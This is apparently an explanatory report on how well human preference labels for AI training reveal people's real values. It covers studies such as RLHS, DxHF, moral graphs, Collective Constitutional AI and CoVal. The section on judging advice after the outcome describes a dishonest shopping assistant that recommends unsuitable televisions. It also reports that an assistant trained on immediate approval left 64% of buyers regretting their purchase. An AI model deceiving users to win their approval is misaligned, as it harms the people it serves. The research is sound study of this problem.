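Epstein and colleagues suspect that people often reply to posts because they object to them. X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post may lead it to show the user more posts to argue with. The researchers have not tested this explanation in an experiment, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

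Choosing the better of two AI answers is more like reposting than replying, because the annotator means to support the answer they pick. The findings are therefore less worrying for preference labels than for social media. They also suggest a test in which researchers survey annotators about their values and compare the responses with the values expressed in the answers each annotator picked and rejected. Chen and colleagues similarly compared stated priorities with ratings in PRISM, but most of the priorities concerned qualities of an AI model, such as creativity, rather than what people value in life.

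### Judging advice after the outcome

People judging advice often have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence their guess. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but no television on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, no purchase 0 and an unsuitable purchase −1. An honest assistant tells the shopper that nothing is suitable, so the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. A dishonest assistant recommends a television, and the shopper is 90% sure that it has 8K resolution. The shopper expects to get 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and so prefers the dishonest assistant, but actually gets −1.

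In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used shopping tasks like this to test whether feedback improves when evaluators see the consequences first. They trained one version of a Llama model on judgments made immediately after a conversation, and another on judgments made after a simulation had shown what the shopper bought and whether it was suitable. A larger language model made the judgments in both cases.

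Two hundred people from Prolific then shopped with the help of one of the two assistants. Each person received a requirement, decided whether to buy, and then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. After learning whether the product met the requirement, buyers could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Average result, from −1 to 1 | Regret rate |
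|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgments after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The assistants would have seemed equally good from the first ratings alone. The experiment shows that people's immediate approval can be a poor guide even to whether advice serves their own aims. An AI judge supplied the training feedback, so the experiment does not show how badly labels from paid people would have misled the assistant.

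Collecting feedback after people see the outcome makes it more likely that their choices reveal their preferences, because fewer choices rest on false beliefs. A simulated outcome can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulation if its answers cannot influence the simulation. The approach suits tasks with a clear result, such as checking whether a television has the required resolution, but is much less useful for deciding whether a novelist who gave up after harsh criticism was better off.

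### Repeated questions and a way to decline

Repeating a comparison tests whether annotators had a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building repeated comparisons into datasets, along with reworded questions and a random order of answers. The number of repetitions matters because asking twice can't always show why annotators changed their answers. Suppose again that 23% of annotators change their pick the second time, either because 46% flip coins or because everyone goes against a settled preference 13% of the time.

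Showing annotators the same pair four times would show whether some of them pick at random or all of them make occasional mistakes. About 17% of all annotators would split their picks two against two if some were picking at random, but only 8% would if everyone made occasional mistakes. Showing the pair three times would not be enough, because about 65% would give the same answer every time in either case.

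Having an annotator label the same pair four times costs four times as much as collecting one label, so a company would probably repeat only a sample of pairs. It would also need to space out the repetitions, because annotators might remember a striking answer and repeat their earlier choice. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would still pass this test, because their choices would be consistent.

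A "no opinion" option lets people avoid inventing a preference, but it can also let them avoid thinking. In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues reported nine experiments on this option in household surveys. People with less education chose it more often, as did people answering questions late in the survey. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time, which suggests that many people who would have chosen it did have opinions.

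Annotation interfaces could let annotators give a reason when they decline to choose between two answers. A single "neutral" button combines three different reasons: "Both answers are equally good", "I can't judge this" and "I don't care which is better". Annotators could still pick whichever option saved them the most work, so a company would have to pay them the same for declining as for choosing and check who declined unusually often.

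### Splitting answers into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes software designed to make careful comparison easier. The software uses GPT-4 to break each answer into short claims, fades the claims that seem less relevant to the question, and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Annotators can still read the original text.

The researchers had 160 Prolific participants judge five pairs of answers from HH-RLHF with the software and five without it. Participants agreed with the dataset's original label 66.3% of the time with the software and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03). They took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison with the software. Agreement rose more, by 6.4 percentage points, among people who were not fully certain of their choices.

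Shi and colleagues call agreement with the original labels "accuracy", but those labels also came from crowdworkers, who may have been wrong. If the original labels were right 75% of the time and errors were independent, the participants' true accuracy would have risen from 73% to 83%, a bigger improvement than the study reports. But for pairs with no right answer, higher agreement would mean only that participants had moved closer to an earlier annotator's taste.

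The method supports the premise that effort and surface features did not decide the choice. It is less suitable for judging tone, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. If two answers made the same criticisms of a novel, one kindly and the other cruelly, lists of their claims would look much the same. GPT-4's wording of the claims could also influence the choice.

### Asking for reasons

Written reasons can help show which value a preference reflects. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark passages they liked or disliked and to give their reasons. The annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47), but hardly at all about which passages to mark and why. They didn't have to mark every good or bad passage, so they might still have accepted each other's reasons.

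The reasons still contained useful information. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers to fix the passages annotators disliked, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. In a comparison judged by four people, the resulting model did better than one trained on ordinary choices between answers.

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a more ambitious method that starts with people's values instead of answers. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond in a difficult situation, such as when a user asks for advice about an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in order to choose a response well, and summarises the reply as a value. Participants then compare pairs of values and say whether someone who moved from one to the other would become wiser. The combined judgments form a "moral graph", with arrows pointing from each value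 to ones that people consider wiser in that situation.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested this method with 500 Americans on three divisive questions. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. That is encouraging, but people can feel well represented by a summary that a chatbot has improved for them. They may also give reasons that sound admirable, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. A participant might endorse "helping people face the truth" in the interview and still choose a flattering assistant at home. The method gives strong evidence of the values people endorse, but researchers would also need to check people's behaviour to show how much those values guide them.

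### Deliberation before judging

Deliberation lets people consider facts and opposing arguments before they give their judgment. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of people answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. In 2019, more than 500 American voters did this over a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell by about half.

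Annotators could read briefing material and discuss a small set of difficult comparisons before labeling them. The results would come closer to informed preferences, and the discussion would show how people weigh one value against another. But deliberation is expensive, and whoever writes the briefing material can influence the outcome. It also measures something different from an ordinary poll, since a population that would prefer frank medical advice after a weekend of discussion may not prefer it now.

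### Public input on an assistant's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training an AI model. Participants voted on statements about how AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned widely supported statements into principles and used them to train a model, a method it called Collective Constitutional AI. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

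These votes are more direct evidence of values than choices between answers, because people supported a stated principle. But as with PRISM's sliders, people could endorse honesty without giving up anything else, and people who support the same principle may want different answers in a particular case.

OpenAI started with particular answers and inferred principles from them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. For each of up to 20 prompts, participants ranked four answers and explained their choices. Three answers represented different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

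OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec and adopted some of them.

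Participants did not have to read the Spec, so the 80% figure does not show that people endorse it. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from human preference data, which may partly explain why it agreed with participants. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each case in isolation. Someone might have approved of erotica in one conversation without considering how the same rule would affect children's safety. All participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

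*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the reasons from this study into a dataset. After ranking the answers, participants had rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. The dataset contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and did not want the answer to hint that poorer people were lazy.

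The researchers tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The criteria were better at predicting the crowd's average ranking, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order.

This is a stronger test than checking reasons against the choices they were meant to explain, because both the answers and some of the judges were new. It supports the premise that preferences reflect reasons people can name. But many of the criteria, such as the request for evidence about basic income, describe a good answer without identifying a value. Hitzig and colleagues note that the ready-made criteria may also have given participants ideas they didn't already have.

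### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers can combine these designs, but not every claim needs all of them. A company choosing between two versions of an assistant may only need to know which its users prefer. The table lists claims from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each needs and the dataset that comes closest to providing it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Closest dataset |
|---|---|---|
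| These annotators, so instructed, picked this answer | The instructions and all the answers on offer | HH-RLHF, read together with the paper that describes its instructions |
| These annotators prefer this answer | Instructions to give their own view, accurate information about the answers, and repeated comparisons | Community Alignment, which asked for personal preferences and includes many written reasons |
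| Users like such answers | Ratings from people with questions of their own, including some ratings after they know how the advice turned out | PRISM, whose participants wrote their own messages but rated the answers immediately |
| This population prefers such answers | A representative sample of people and requests, with the share who prefer each answer | Zhang and colleagues' YouGov survey in five countries, though it covered only 60 requests |
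| These annotators hold this value | Comparisons that separate the value from style and other motives, stated reasons, and an independent measure of the value | PRISM for its survey of the same people, and CoVal for its criteria |
| This population holds this value | The same evidence about values from a representative sample, and a check that different groups understand the questions alike | None of these: the YouGov survey has the best sample, but lacks the evidence about why people chose as they did |
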